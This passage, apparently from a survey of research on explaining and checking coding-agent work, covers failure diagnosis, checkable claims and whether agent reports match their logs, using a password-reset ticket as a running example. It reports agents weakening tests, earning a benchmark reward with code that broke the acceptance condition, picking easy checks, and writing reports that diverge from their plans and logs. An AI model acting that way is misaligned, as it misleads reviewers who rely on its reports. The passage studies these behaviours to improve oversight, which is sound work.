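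Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest combining their interface with cognitive forcing functions, which are designs that make people think before they accept an answer. For the password ticket, the reviewer might have to say which behaviour they want tested before seeing what the agent tested. The researchers also propose showing what the agent did not do, including information it couldn't find and approaches it abandoned. Some participants wanted to edit the requirements and assumptions and have the agent act on the changes. This would help when the list is wrong or when people change their minds about what counts as correct, as several did during the first study.

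Zhang and colleagues try to make checking more active with HANSEL, a tool that finds the web pages an agent relied on and opens them with the same filters and search terms the agent used. The user can then try a different filter or correct the search. In a test with 14 people, those who completed a task correctly did so faster and with less effort when using HANSEL. That result excludes people who got the task wrong, so it doesn't show that HANSEL reduces overreliance. HANSEL also found only 86% of the pages that mattered, so a user who looked at nothing else would miss the rest.

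Dissanayake and colleagues propose telling users what a passing test shows and which requirements it doesn't cover, and helping them build a test for those requirements. They would offer this help selectively, for example after a failure or before an important handover. They haven't tested the proposal, but it fits their results better than a general reminder to be careful. Even a visible failure seemed to lose its effect after one correct task, and a standing warning that agents make mistakes would probably lose its effect as quickly. If a note beside the merge button said that no test resets a password, the reviewer would at least know what to do next.

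## Explaining why a run failed

Once a reviewer knows that a run failed, their task changes from deciding whether to accept the work to finding the cause and choosing a repair. The repair may be a change to the code, the tests, or the agent's instructions or tools. An explanation is useful here if it leads to a repair that works on this task and preferably on similar ones later.

### Symptom, first mistake and preventing condition

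Suppose the team runs its full test suite after the agent has finished the password ticket. One test fails, because a session opened before a password reset still works afterwards. There are three different answers to the question of what went wrong:

| | In the password case | Repair it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Visible error | The security test fails | Change the code until the test passes |
| First mistake | At step 3, the agent assumed that the logout was a fault | Resume the run from step 3 with a correction |
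| Preventing condition | Nothing the agent read said that a reset must end all sessions | Add the rule to the agent's standing instructions |

The visible error is only a symptom, and an agent given only that error might weaken the test to make it pass. Correcting step 3 fixes only this run, while adding the rule also helps with the next ticket about sessions.

Research on failed runs mostly looks for the first mistake. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, give a definition that later work has adopted. Let Z(τ) be 1 if the run τ failed and 0 if it succeeded. Replace the mistaken action at step t with a correct one, keep everything before it, and adjust the later actions so that they are correct too. If τ′ is the resulting run, the mistake is a decisive error when

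Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ′) = 0

A run can contain several decisive errors. In the password case, the agent could have avoided the failure by asking whether the logout was deliberate, either at step 3 or just before the edit, or by running the full test suite at step 38 and undoing its change. Zhang and colleagues choose the earliest error by convention, while *DeFA* (2026) compares how directly each candidate explains the failure. Both methods consider only steps the agent took, so neither can identify a missing rule or a bug in the software that runs the agent as the cause.

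### Joshi's failure reports

Joshi (2026), in *XAI for Coding Agent Failures*, built a system that turns the trace of a failed run into a report. It works in four stages:

1. It extracts features such as error messages and the number of steps. GPT-4 receives these with a list of failure categories and returns a category, its reasoning and a confidence score.
2. It draws a flow diagram of the agent's reasoning, tool calls, errors and decisions, and highlights where the run failed.
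3. GPT-4 writes an account of the root cause, how it led to the failure, and whether settings such as the step limit contributed.
4. It describes the smallest change that would have led to success. It then recommends immediate fixes, such as a higher step limit or a better prompt, and longer-term ones, such as further training of the model.

The recommendations depend on the category, so a wrong label can lead straight to a wrong repair.

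Joshi derived the categories from 32 failures in 87 runs of a GPT-4 agent on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems.

| Category | What happened | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| Iterative refinement | Exceeded the step limit without progress | 18 |
| Understanding | Misunderstood the problem | 9 |
| Code generation | Wrote faulty logic | 2 |
| Testing and validation | Did not run the tests | 2 |
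| Planning | Split the problem up wrongly | 1 |

These categories mix symptoms with causes. Misunderstanding the problem is a mistake that could explain a failure, but exceeding the step limit is just how a run ended. Joshi set the limit at 1, 2, 5 or 10 steps, and notes that limits of one or two caused failures even when the agent's approach was sound. The 56% share of failures attributed to exceeding the limit is therefore more a result of the experiment's design than a finding about coding agents.

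The paper also contradicts itself about planning. Its text puts planning failures at 43.8% and recommends better prompts to prevent them, but its table lists only one in 32 failures, or about 3%, under planning. A team that followed the text would start with the rarest problem in the table. The 43.8% figure equals 14 of 32, the number of failures outside the step-limit category, so all 14 may have been counted as planning failures.

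The automatic labels were correct for 26 of the 32 failures. Labelling every failure "exceeded the step limit" would have been correct for 18. Of the labels GPT-4 gave with high confidence, 19 of 21 were correct, compared with 7 of the other 11. Accuracy on new failures may well be lower, because the categories came from the same 32 cases.

### What the study of 20 people supports

Joshi tested the reports on ten developers and ten people in roles such as product management and design. Each person examined three different failures, one with the raw trace, one with the trace and an explanation from a general-purpose model of their choice, and one with the system's report. They identified the cause and proposed a fix, which two experts rated.

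| | Raw trace | General model | Joshi's report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers: root-cause accuracy | 42% | 68% | 89% |
| Developers: time to understand | 8.4 min | 5.2 min | 3.0 min |
| Developers: quality of fix (1 to 5) | 2.6 | 3.4 | 4.3 |
| Developers: confidence (1 to 7) | 3.2 | 4.8 | 6.1 |
| Others: root-cause accuracy | 18% | 52% | 76% |

Each developer saw one failure per condition, so each accuracy figure averages only ten people's answers. These averages aren't all multiples of 10%, as they would be if each answer were marked right or wrong, so some answers must have earned partial credit. The paper gives no scoring rule. If the scoring used the system's own categories, developers could have scored well by repeating the label in the report.

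The ratings of the fixes have a similar weakness, because the report recommends a fix and the experts noted that participants drew on it. Joshi calls the recommended fixes "tested" but describes no rerun in which one worked. The results also don't separate out the cases where the report's diagnosis was wrong. These cases matter most because a reader who is more confident in a wrong diagnosis will probably take longer to abandon it.

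Despite these problems, developers probably do find causes faster and more often from an organised account than from a raw trace, since the difference is large and other evidence supports this. In *AgentStepper*, Hutter and Pradel (2026) gave students and doctoral candidates failed runs to diagnose. Those with raw logs found the bug in 2 of 12 attempts, compared with 6 of 10 for those with a debugger that laid the run out as a conversation and summarised each message in one sentence. The debugger did not diagnose the bug. In both tasks the bug was in the program that runs the agent, and in one of them it stopped the agent's edits from reaching the code, which better decisions by the model could not have fixed.

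The advantage over general-purpose models is less certain. Participants chose their own model, so the result could reflect differences between models as well as the report's format. They also got the diagram, the written cause and the recommendations together, so it is impossible to tell which part helped. A single author built the system, chose the failures and ran the study. The mix of failures is weak evidence of how current agents fail on long tasks, because it comes from an old model solving short problems, often with too few steps.

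### Checking steps against criteria

*VeriLA* (Sung, Kim and Zhang, 2025) checks each step of a run against standards that people wrote in advance. In its test, a planning agent splits a maths problem into small tasks, such as a subtraction, and gives each to a specialised agent. People define what each agent should receive and return, and what counts as a good result. A language model scores each output against these criteria. A small trained classifier then combines the scores with signs of the agent's uncertainty and the step's position in the plan, and marks the step as passed or failed.

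In one example, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each. The first subtraction agent reports that 5 eggs remain after breakfast instead of 13. The next agent returns nothing, so the last one has nothing to multiply by the price. The user sees that the total is missing, but checking every step can lead them back to the first subtraction.

The evidence for these verdicts is that they matched human labels about 88% of the time on average across four sets of maths problems. For one set, three crowd workers labelled 1,975 steps. Their agreement was only moderate (a kappa of 0.41, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), so the researchers kept only the 973 steps on which all three agreed. The accuracy figure for that set therefore leaves out the steps that people found hard to judge. The researchers also removed problems for which the planning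 agent had made a bad plan, so the test can't show whether *VeriLA* would reveal a planning mistake. They have planned a user study but not yet run it.

For the password ticket, a criterion such as "find out whether behaviour is deliberate before changing it" would catch the mistake at step 3, but someone would have to think of the criterion before the failure.

### Comparing runs to find what changed

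A team that maintains an agent often has another clue, because it knows an earlier version worked. *AgentLens* (Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company Explyt uses this clue to find faults in the coding assistant it sells. The assistant regularly works through 16 tasks, each with two simulated users, one neutral and one rude. A language model then reviews every run on five points, including the final result, compliance with instructions and use of tools. Like the rubrics that Chaduvula and colleagues used, these reviews cover the whole trace, but they are written accounts with links to the evidence. The system compares the new version with an earlier one and alerts the developers if the new one is significantly worse.

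One such comparison helped to expose a race condition, a bug in which the result depends on the timing of two operations. The final answers had looked normal. In its published review, the reviewing model named and linked to an exception that crashed one run, but it didn't mention the race condition that caused the exception, so the developers still had to find the cause. They could also have overlooked the exception, because the model rated the version that crashed better on tool stability in seven comparisons and worse in only four.

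In another case, the model Kimi K2.6 came last in the ranking. The reviews showed that 20 of 21 runs had malformed tool calls, and Podivilov and colleagues blame the service they used to access the model. This is plausible, but 15 of the reviews also describe the agent repeating almost the same faulty call after an error message had named the missing fields. The reviews document the malformed calls well but do not show how much the model was at fault. Running the same model through another service would help to settle this.

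These examples are most of the evidence that the diagnoses are right. From small internal experiments, Podivilov and colleagues had the impression that the reviewing model agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other, but they have published no formal study. When GPT-5.5 and Sonnet 4.6 judged the same pairs of runs, they picked different winners in 23% of comparisons, usually because each favored its own model family. Even a real failure may not be a regression. In five repeats with an identical setup, 16 of the 32 combinations of task and user passed the formal checks in some repeats and failed them in others.

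### One cause where there were several

Failure explanations mislead mainly by fluently describing one cause when several contributed. Joshi acknowledges that the system sometimes did this, and its wrong labels typically came from runs with more than one problem. Other systems are designed to find a single cause. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) prompts a model to find "the SINGLE critical step". *ReCast* (2026) defines the root cause as unique. The paper warns that the remaining steps may also contain errors, but a developer who sees only the named step won't see that warning.

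In the password case, any one of several changes would have prevented the failure. Suppose the explanation reads "the run failed because the agent did not run the full test suite". This is true, and the obvious fix is to make the agent always run every test. But the agent still won't have the security rule, so it may break the rule again in code that no test covers.

Other failures need more than one repair. For example, an agent might build a sign-up form that accepts invalid email addresses and saves birth dates in the wrong format. Each mistake causes one test to fail, so correcting only one still leaves a failed run. If we change only one step at a time, neither mistake is decisive. If we assume, as Zhang and colleagues do, that everything after the correction goes right, the earlier mistake counts as decisive and the diagnosis omits the later one. A developer who fixed only the earlier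 mistake would find the other test still failing.

Benchmarks for diagnosis can hide the difficulty of explaining runs that contain several mistakes. *TrajAudit* (Wang, Xie and Huo, 2026) is a collection of failed coding-agent runs, each labelled with its earliest decisive error. It includes only runs with exactly one failing test, because several failing tests may reflect several separate mistakes. This restriction reduced the set from 364 runs to 102. A tool that does well on these runs may still do badly on runs with several failing tests.

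Labels can also name a single cause when experts would disagree about it. In *DoVer*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) re-examined 29 of the failures that Zhang and colleagues had labelled and considered 14 of the labels uncertain. In nine of these, the agents had tried several plans, each of which could have its own decisive error. In the other five, it was hard to blame one agent. For example, a coordinating agent told a web-browsing agent to click on a control that didn't exist, and the web-browsing agent clicked on something unrelated instead of reporting the problem.

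*Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) instead aims to identify every step where the agent made a mistake that contributed to the failure and that it never corrected. This suits the sign-up form case, where the developer needs to know about both mistakes, but it would still leave out a missing rule.

Wrong diagnoses lead to wrong repairs. In *From Empirical Evaluation to Context-Aware Enhancement* (2025), a study of language models that repair code, misidentifying the root cause accounted for 44% of the failed repairs. The resulting patches changed the wrong place or used the wrong logic. Reasonable-looking suggestions can also mislead people. *Do AI models help produce verified bug fixes?* (2025) describes programmers who followed such suggestions in fruitless directions, though the suggestions came from GPT-4o mini, a small and now old model.

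### Trying the repair

Developers want a diagnosis they can act on, but an actionable diagnosis can still be wrong. *Explaining GitHub Actions Failures with Large Language Models* (2025) calls an explanation actionable if it gives clear steps that developers can carry out without further clarification or outside resources. "Raise the step limit from 10 to 20" meets this standard whether or not the limit caused the failure.

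Clearer wording doesn't guarantee better repairs either. In *Beyond the Traceback* (2026), programmers found error messages rewritten by a language model more readable, but they didn't fix significantly more bugs or fix them significantly faster. *From Program Slices to Causal Clarity* (2026) found that repairs succeeded more often when the explanation of the failure scored higher for quality, but this is only an association, possibly because bugs that are easy to explain are also easy to fix.

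The most direct test of a diagnosis is to change the suspected cause and run the agent again. *DoVer* automates this for groups of agents. A language model divides the failed run into separate attempts and suggests a cause for each. It then rewrites the plan or instruction at that point, and the agents continue from there three times. On 63 attempts at fairly easy tasks, the results were:

| Result | Share of diagnoses |
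|---|---|
| Validated: at least two of the three reruns succeeded | 35% |
| Partially validated: the agents followed the change and made progress | 13% |
| Refuted: the agents followed the change but made little or no progress | 24% |
| Inconclusive, often because the agents did not follow the change | 29% |

One refuted diagnosis blamed an agent for not finding a file it had already opened. On two harder sets of tasks, 58% and 67% of the diagnoses were inconclusive. Some of the agents couldn't follow the new instruction, for instance because they had no tool for scrolling to the bottom of a page. When Ma and colleagues added that tool and improved PDF handling, *DoVer* could repair three runs that had been inconclusive, so the missing abilities were part of the cause in those runs.

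Wang and colleagues tested 30 of their own labels in a similar way. They corrected the labelled step in each run and resumed the agent from there, and all 30 runs succeeded. They point out that this doesn't prove the step was the only cause.

A rerun can also succeed by luck. If an agent would have succeeded 40% of the time with no correction, the chance of at least two successes in three reruns is

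3 × 0.4² × 0.6 + 0.4³ ≈ 0.35

so even a useless correction would pass *DoVer*'s test about a third of the time. The remedy is to rerun the agent without the correction as well, as in the earlier test of its label for the password ticket. If it leaves the session check alone much more often with the security rule in its instructions than without it, adding the rule is a repair that works, whatever else also went wrong.

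## Explanations whose claims a reviewer can check

Rerunning an agent can test a diagnosis, but a reviewer who is deciding whether to merge a patch usually wants something quicker. A checkable claim is a statement in an explanation that the reviewer can test for less effort than redoing the work. For the password ticket, the agent could report its edit in either of these ways:

> The session check now works correctly and follows good practice.

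> A session opened before a password reset still works afterwards. The test "old session after reset" shows this and takes three minutes to run.

Testing the claim about good practice would require reviewing the whole change, but a reviewer can test the claim about old sessions by running one command. A reviewer who knows that a reset should end every session could then reject the patch without reading the code.

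### The argument from verification

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they help people check the AI's answer. The argument has five steps:

1. A person and an AI together should decide better than either would alone. Otherwise the better of the two could simply decide.
2. To achieve this, the person must accept the AI's right answers and reject its wrong ones.
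3. A person who can't tell them apart has to trust the AI blindly or ignore it, and neither policy beats the better of the two.
4. Most explanations describe how the AI reached its answer, which rarely settles whether the answer is right. The AI may be wrong for a credible reason or right for a bad one.
5. An explanation therefore helps if it lets the person check the answer for less effort than finding it.

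The clearest example is a maze. If an AI only says that the maze has a way out, a person has to solve it to know whether that is true. If the AI draws its path, the person can follow the line and check whether it crosses a wall. Many problems in computer science are also easier to check than to solve. For example, colouring the points of a network with three colours so that no neighbours match can take exponentially long, but checking a finished colouring only requires looking at each connection once.

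In the maze check, an unbroken path proves there is a way out, but a path that crosses a wall doesn't prove there is none. Software tests usually work the other way round, since a failed test can show that a patch is faulty but a passing test can't show that it is correct.

Some claims also need more evidence than others. Suppose an AI says which of three exits has the shortest route. Fok and Weld expect that drawing only that route would help little, and that people would need to see the best route to each exit. An agent that claims to have made the simplest possible fix likewise has to show the alternatives.

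Fok and Weld sorted 29 results from earlier experiments by whether the explanation let people check the AI's answer. In all five where it did, people working with the AI beat both people alone and the AI alone. The same happened in three of the other 24, but in those three it also happened when people saw only the AI's answer and its confidence.

The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld sorted the experiments themselves, knowing the results. Two of the experiments gave people written reasons to help them answer multiple-choice questions about long texts. Fok and Weld classed the explanations as checkable in only one of the two, apparently because only one set was interactive.

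Their standard for success is also stricter than the one used here, under which an explanation succeeds if a reviewer decides better with it than without it. Their table lists heatmaps for deceptive reviews as failures, although such heatmaps raised people's accuracy in the data that Guo and colleagues reanalysed. Step 3 is also too strong, because in the earlier merge problem a test improved the reviewer's decisions without establishing whether any patch was correct. Fok and Weld partly allow for this, because they treat checkability as a matter of degree and expect that even a drawing of 90% of the path would help.

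### How the cost of checking affects overreliance

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, ran five experiments with 731 people recruited online to test how the effort of checking an AI's answer affects people's reliance on it. They expected people to weigh that effort against what they gain from a right answer, and to accept the AI's answer when checking didn't seem worth it.

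Participants had to say which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. When it was wrong, any path it showed went through a wall. The first four experiments gave these results:

| Change | Effect on overreliance |
|---|---|
| Highlighting the AI's path in a small or medium maze | No detectable difference |
| Highlighting the path in a large maze | Lower |
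| Writing the path out ("left, up, right") instead of highlighting it | Higher, and no better than showing no path |
| Turning the path blue once it crosses a wall | Down to 0%, in a group of 15 people |
| Paying 50 cents instead of 1 cent for each correct answer | Lower |

In a small maze, finding the exit takes about as little effort as following the AI's path, so the path doesn't save effort. The researchers had expected the path to help in medium mazes too, but they detected no benefit there. In the fifth experiment, people put a higher price on explanations that were easier to read and on those for harder mazes.

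Reviewing a large patch is more like solving a large maze, so a checkable claim could save the reviewer a lot of work, but it still has to be easy to follow. A sentence such as "the test output confirms this" is like the written directions for the maze, because the reviewer must first find the right place in the trace. A link to step 38 is closer to the highlighted path. Zhang and colleagues, who built HANSEL, describe a similar problem with web agents, where an ordinary link may lose the agent's filters and the user must restore them before checking anything.

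The mazes were easier to check than a real agent's work in one respect. Every path to a wrong exit contained a visible fault, whereas an agent's account of a faulty patch can consist entirely of true statements, as the summary of the password run did. The experiments show that people check more when checking is easy, but not that they would notice what an account leaves out.

### Useful explanations that prove nothing

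The strongest objection to Fok and Weld is that some explanations teach people or redirect their attention without giving them anything to check. In Buçinca and colleagues' study, contrastive explanations made people better at choosing exercises later on their own. An agent might also remark that it can't tell from the password ticket whether the logout is deliberate. That remark isn't evidence for or against the patch, but it could still be the most useful sentence in the agent's report, because it may lead the reviewer to ask someone who knows the security rules.

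Fok and Weld could reply that such a remark does make checking easier, since working out what to check is often the hard part. *Looks Fine to Me* supports this reply, because many of its participants chose a check that couldn't reveal the defect. But if every helpful hint counts as help with checking, hardly any result could count against the theory.

The reply also doesn't cover teaching, where an explanation helps with later decisions that come without one. Fok and Weld accept this and limit their claim to single decisions. They expect explanations to be more useful for debugging a model, auditing it or learning from it. They also mention systems that give evidence for and against several options and leave the choice to the person. Their argument is therefore good advice on helping a reviewer with the current patch, but it is too narrow to define a useful explanation.

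### When a check is worth the time

Suppose, in an invented example, that a patch is faulty with probability 0.3, that an undetected fault costs 240 minutes of work later, and that a check finds 80% of faults. If we ignore false alarms and the time needed to repair a fault, the check saves an average of

0.3 × 0.8 × 240 = 57.6 minutes

If the reviewer must read the whole change for 60 minutes to find that many faults, checking loses 2.4 minutes on average. If the agent names a test that finds as many and takes 3 minutes to run, checking gains 54.6 minutes. In general, a check pays when

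p × d × L > c

where p is the chance of a fault, d is the share of faults the check finds, L is the later cost of a fault and c is the cost of the check.

A quick check can be worth running even if it finds far fewer faults than reading would. The 3-minute test is worthwhile if it finds more than about 4% of faults. A good test also makes reading less worthwhile. If the test catches 80% of faults, only about 8% of the patches that pass it are faulty. An hour of reading that finds 80% of those faulty patches then saves only about 15 minutes.

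A test that can't find the faults can do harm if it leads a reviewer to skip reading that would have been worth the time. If an undetected fault wastes 480 minutes, an hour of reading saves 115.2 minutes, a net gain of 55.2. A reviewer who skips the reading because a 3-minute test passed loses that gain as well as the 3 minutes, and ends up 58.2 minutes worse off than if they had only read.

### Bug explanations that a computer can run

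Kang, Ruan and Roychoudhury (2025), in *AutoCodeSherpa*, built a system that writes its explanation of a bug as code, so that a reviewer or another program can run it. The explanation has three parts:

- an input condition, which describes the inputs that trigger the bug;
- an infection condition, which describes what is wrong inside the program at a particular line;
- an output condition, which describes the visible fault.

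One example is a bug in SymPy, a Python library for algebra. When a user asked for the numerical value of one custom function applied to another, SymPy returned an expression instead of a number. For f(g(2)), it returned "f(g(2))" instead of 16. The input condition covers f(g(x)) for a range of whole numbers x. The infection condition is that, at a certain line, the argument of a function is itself a function. The output condition is that the result is still an expression when it should be a number.

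Kang and colleagues express the link between the conditions as

{I} P {O}

This means that if program P starts with an input that satisfies the input condition I, and P finishes, then the output condition O holds at the end. A similar statement requires the infection condition to be true at its line for inputs that satisfy I and false there for all other inputs.

AutoCodeSherpa builds and checks the conditions as follows:

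1. A language model reads the bug report and lists several inputs that should trigger the bug, with the expected and actual results.
2. It turns them into a property-based test, which generates many inputs and checks the same property for each. The test must fail on the buggy program, or the model has to try again.
3. The system runs the test and looks for inputs that fail for an unrelated reason or don't fail at all. The model rewrites the test until every generated input triggers the reported bug.
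4. Other agents search the code for suspicious functions and propose infection conditions. The system rejects any condition that is false for an input that triggers the bug, or true in an unrelated test.

To check a patch, the system applies it and runs the property-based test again. If the fault still appears for any generated input, the patch fails. The test only samples the possible inputs, so a pass doesn't prove that the bug is gone.

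Kang and colleagues tried the system on 500 reported issues from 12 open-source Python projects, and it produced a test for 433 of them. The input condition was correct in 85.7% of these tests and the output condition in 79.0%, but both were correct in only 73.4%. Of the 1,001 infection conditions, which covered 289 issues, 79.7% were correct. Only 51.6% of the first drafts were correct, so running and correcting the tests made a large difference.

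An explanation can state correct conditions and still get the cause wrong. In the web framework Django, two functions had the same name, and one only called the other. The explanation placed the bug in the caller, but it was in the function being called.

The researchers then used the tests to filter 396 patches written by the coding agent SpecRover, of which 245 were wrong. They compared the results with those of tests from SpecRover and from OpenHands, another coding agent.

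| Source of the test | Wrong patches rejected (of 245) | Correct patches rejected (of 151) |
|---|---|---|
| AutoCodeSherpa | 105 | 19 |
| OpenHands | 47 | 15 |
| SpecRover | 29 | 4 |

AutoCodeSherpa rejected more than twice as many wrong patches as either agent, but it accepted 140 wrong ones. Before the test, a patch had a 38% chance of being correct. Failing the test lowered that chance to 15%, and passing raised it only to 49%. A reviewer could reasonably send back a patch that failed, but would need other evidence before merging one that passed.

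The tests missed 140 patches for three reasons. In 53 cases, the test only checked whether the program raised an exception (an error that interrupts it), so any patch that stopped the exception would pass. In 51, the bug report did not fully describe the correct behaviour. The other 36 patches fixed the reported problem, but the project's developers had changed more than the report asked for, so it seems unfair to blame the tests for those.

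The explanations also helped another system, Agentless, fix bugs, raising the share of its patches that passed the developers' tests from 29.2% to 47.0%. But no human reviewers took part in these experiments. Kang and colleagues think developers would probably trust conditions this accurate, because an earlier survey found that about three quarters of developers would trust a debugging tool that was right about 75% of the time. Such trust would be a problem if it led developers to merge every patch that passes.

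### Explanations tied to security findings

Johnson, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2026), in *Code-Grounded Agentic Explanations for Static Analysis Vulnerability Findings*, tested checkable explanations on people. Their tool, SAFE, explains warnings from a static analyser, a program that looks for security flaws in code without running it. The analyser applies fixed rules, and many of its warnings are false alarms. For some flaws, it also reports a data flow, such as the path of a value from a web form to a database query.

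An earlier study with 20 participants and a workshop with 19 practitioners led to five requirements. Explanations should

- be concise and easy to understand,
- link to the warning, the affected code and the data flow,
- help developers decide what matters and how to start fixing it,
- appear in the editor where developers work,
- link to evidence and indicate uncertainty.

The earlier version of SAFE sent a language model a single request with the warning and a short piece of code. In the redesigned version, an agent must look up the rule that produced the warning and read the flagged code and both ends of the data flow before it writes anything. The agent can't change the code or overrule the analyser. Each step of the data flow links to its line of code, and the analyser's original message stays available for comparison.

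Twenty-four people, ten of them software developers, used both versions in a crossover experiment. Each person spent 15 minutes on up to five warnings with one version, then 15 minutes on different warnings with the other. The researchers varied which version came first and which warnings went with it. For each warning, participants judged whether the flaw was real and proposed a fix. The code came from an unpublished training application, so the models are unlikely to have seen it.

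| Measure | Earlier version | Redesign | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usability score (0 to 100) | 77.3 | 85.0 | 0.011 |
| Correct judgements of warnings | 46% | 53% | 0.59 |
| Correct fixes for real flaws | 19% | 41% | 0.069 |
| Minutes per warning | 5.1 | 4.7 | 0.21 |

Only the improvement in usability is statistically significant. The odds of a better fix were 2.6 times as high with the redesign, but the 95% interval runs from 0.93 to 7.09, which includes 1 (equal odds). Participants rated the redesign 0.67 points higher out of 5 for giving clear next steps. That difference narrowly missed significance after the researchers corrected for testing five ratings (p = 0.057). Trust barely changed (+0.04).

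The results on judgements are weak evidence either way, because participants reached only 124 of the 240 possible decisions. The experiment also can't isolate the effect of checkable evidence, because the two versions differed in layout, text and how they generated explanations, and people could click through data-flow steps in both. In interviews, participants mostly credited the redesign's clearer organisation.

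Participants did use the links from data-flow steps to the code. Of the 16 people whose use the software logged, 11 followed them, 106 times in all. Several said that the links made a warning easier to find and understand, but that their trust depended on their own reading of the code. In 20 of the 24 interviews, participants wanted the tool to find and explain problems and the developer to make the final judgement. Flat trust ratings are not a failure if an explanation is meant to help people check. However, it remains unproven that the people who followed the links judged the warnings better.

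### Bundling an explanation with its evidence

SAFE keeps its evidence in the editor, where it helps the person fixing the code. An investigator who looks at a decision months later needs the explanation and its evidence in one record. Chaduvula and colleagues propose the Minimal Explanation Packet, which combines an explanation with the evidence behind it and the results of checks on it. For a classifier, the packet could hold word scores and a test of whether they stay stable when the input changes slightly. For an agent, it would hold tool calls, snapshots of the agent's state and flags for broken rules. Chaduvula and colleagues also recommend pointing out where the agent's stated intentions and actions differ.

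Raza, Radwan and colleagues (2026), in *Transparency in Agentic AI*, give a fuller specification. Their packet contains:

- a short plan, with the main decisions and the alternatives the agent rejected;
- references to the sources the agent used;
- the inputs, outputs and errors of its tools;
- any safety rules it triggered and any differences in how it treats groups of people;
- digital signatures and timestamps;
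- estimates of energy use and computing, where available.

The system releases a decision only if the packet passes several checks. The packet must carry valid signatures, and its hashes must match the trace. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. The agent's actions must also agree closely enough with its plan, and any difference between groups must stay below a set limit. If a check fails, the system alerts a person and rolls the decision back.

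A packet like this would make some claims much easier to check. A reviewer who reads "all tests pass" could open the test command and its output, and know that nobody had edited them since. But the faulty password patch could pass every check. The log would be genuine, and the agent would have changed the session check and run the session tests, as planned. The checks establish that the record is intact and consistent, but they don't show whether the patch is right, which the reviewer needs to know.

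Raza and colleagues present the packet as a proposal and leave user studies and working deployments to future work. For code review, the packet's fields on energy use and differences between groups would rarely help. A list of requirements that no test covers would help more, but the specification doesn't include one.

### What a passed check leaves open

A passed check supports only what it tests, and an agent that chooses its own checks may choose easy ones, even without meaning to deceive anyone. An agent that overlooked password resets while editing the code will probably overlook them again when it picks a test. Its report might then give the reviewer a claim that is true and quick to check but doesn't show whether password resets still work.

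One remedy is to let something other than the working agent choose the checks. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026) describes a system that extracts the claims from a finished run, works out what must be true for each claim to hold, runs the necessary checks and lists whatever remains unresolved. In one case, an agent had earned a benchmark's reward with code that broke the task's stated acceptance condition, and the system produced a counterexample that anyone could run. A verifier built from language models may still miss the same errors as the agent, so it helps if reviewers name at least one check themselves, preferably before they read the agent's list.

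Reviewers can also check whether a test failed before the edit, as AutoCodeSherpa requires of its own tests. The session-expiry tests in the password case presumably passed before and after the edit, so they don't show that the edit fixed anything. A test that resets a password and checks that the user stays logged in would fail on the old code and pass on the new.

Even that test can't show whether the logout was deliberate. To find out, the reviewer has to check the security rules or ask the people who wrote them.

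## Whether an explanation is true

A reviewer can check a claim about the code by running a test, but it is much harder to check a claim about why the agent made an edit. An explanation may be true in one respect and false in another. It is accurate to the record if it correctly states what the agent did, and faithful if it correctly states what caused the decision. Its plausibility is how convincing it seems to the reader.

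In the password case, suppose the agent edited the session-expiry check only because it came first in the search results, and then ran only the session tests. Each of these explanations has just one of the three properties:

| Explanation | Accurate to the record | Faithful | Plausible |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I edited this check because its file is the shortest, then ran the session tests." | Yes | No | No |
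| "I edited this check because it was my first search result, then ran every test." | No | Yes | No |
| "I edited this check because it decides when sessions end, then ran every test." | No | No | Yes |

The reason in the last row correctly describes the code, since the check does decide when sessions end, but it isn't why the agent made the edit. "All tests pass" is false because the agent ran only some of the tests, and a security test in the full suite fails. "The session tests pass" would be accurate.

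An explanation can also have all three properties even when the patch is faulty. If the agent had edited the check because the ticket complained about logouts, it could say so truthfully and convincingly, but the edit would still remove a security protection.

Researchers don't always mean the same thing by "faithful". *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) follows the common definition of faithfulness as how accurately an explanation represents the model's reasoning, but some studies of coding agents call a report "unfaithful" when it misstates the record.

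### Comparing plans and reports with the log

*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* compared what agents wrote about their work with what they did. It used 5,851 sessions, containing 355,942 tool calls, from SWE-chat, a public collection of developers' work with coding agents in their own projects. Claude Code accounts for 83% of the sessions.

A session can leave the agent's plan, a log of its tool calls and its final report. The researchers sorted the steps in all three into six types, such as reading, writing and executing. They then measured how far the log L departed from the plan P:

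divergence = 1 − LCS(P, L) / |P|

Here |P| is the number of planned steps, and LCS is the length of the longest series of steps that occurs in both records in the same order. Suppose the agent plans to read the session code, change it, run the tests and update the documentation, but skips the last step. Three of the four planned steps occur in order, so the divergence is 0.25.

Divergence averaged 0.36 across the 2,646 sessions with both a plan and a log, and agents never carried out about 28% of their planned steps. Departing from a plan can be reasonable, because the agent may learn something that makes the plan obsolete. Developers were no more likely to change an agent's code later when the agent had departed further from its plan (odds ratio 1.00, 95% interval 0.74 to 1.35). The measure is also coarse, so an agent that planned to test a password reset but ran the session tests instead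 would show no divergence, because both count as executing.

The final reports mentioned only 9.4% of the agent's actions on average. A language model that tried to reconstruct the types of action in the log from the report alone scored 0.20 on average, where 1 is perfect. Both figures are low mostly because the reports were much shorter than the sessions. The median session had 59 actions, and the median report contained four claims. The researchers matched each claim to at most one action, even a broad claim such as "I read all the session code", so four claims could cover no more than 7% of 59 actions.

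According to the abstract, these figures are unrelated to whether a developer later had to correct the work. In the full analysis, however, reports left out slightly more, by 1.6 percentage points, in sessions where developers later changed the agent's code.

The researchers also tested whether reports resemble the plan more than the log. For each report, they calculated the share of its steps that occur in order in the plan and subtracted the share that occur in order in the log. The median difference was zero, so reports generally did not resemble the plan more. However, the difference tended to increase with divergence (a rank correlation of 0.55). A report that describes a planned reset test the agent never ran would fit this pattern.

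Part of that correlation is built into the measures. If every planned step occurs in the log in order, anything in the report that matches the plan also matches the log, and the difference can't be above zero. The researchers controlled for the lengths of the three records, but this doesn't remove the problem. They also point out that the drift doesn't establish intent or show that the reports were wrong about outcomes.

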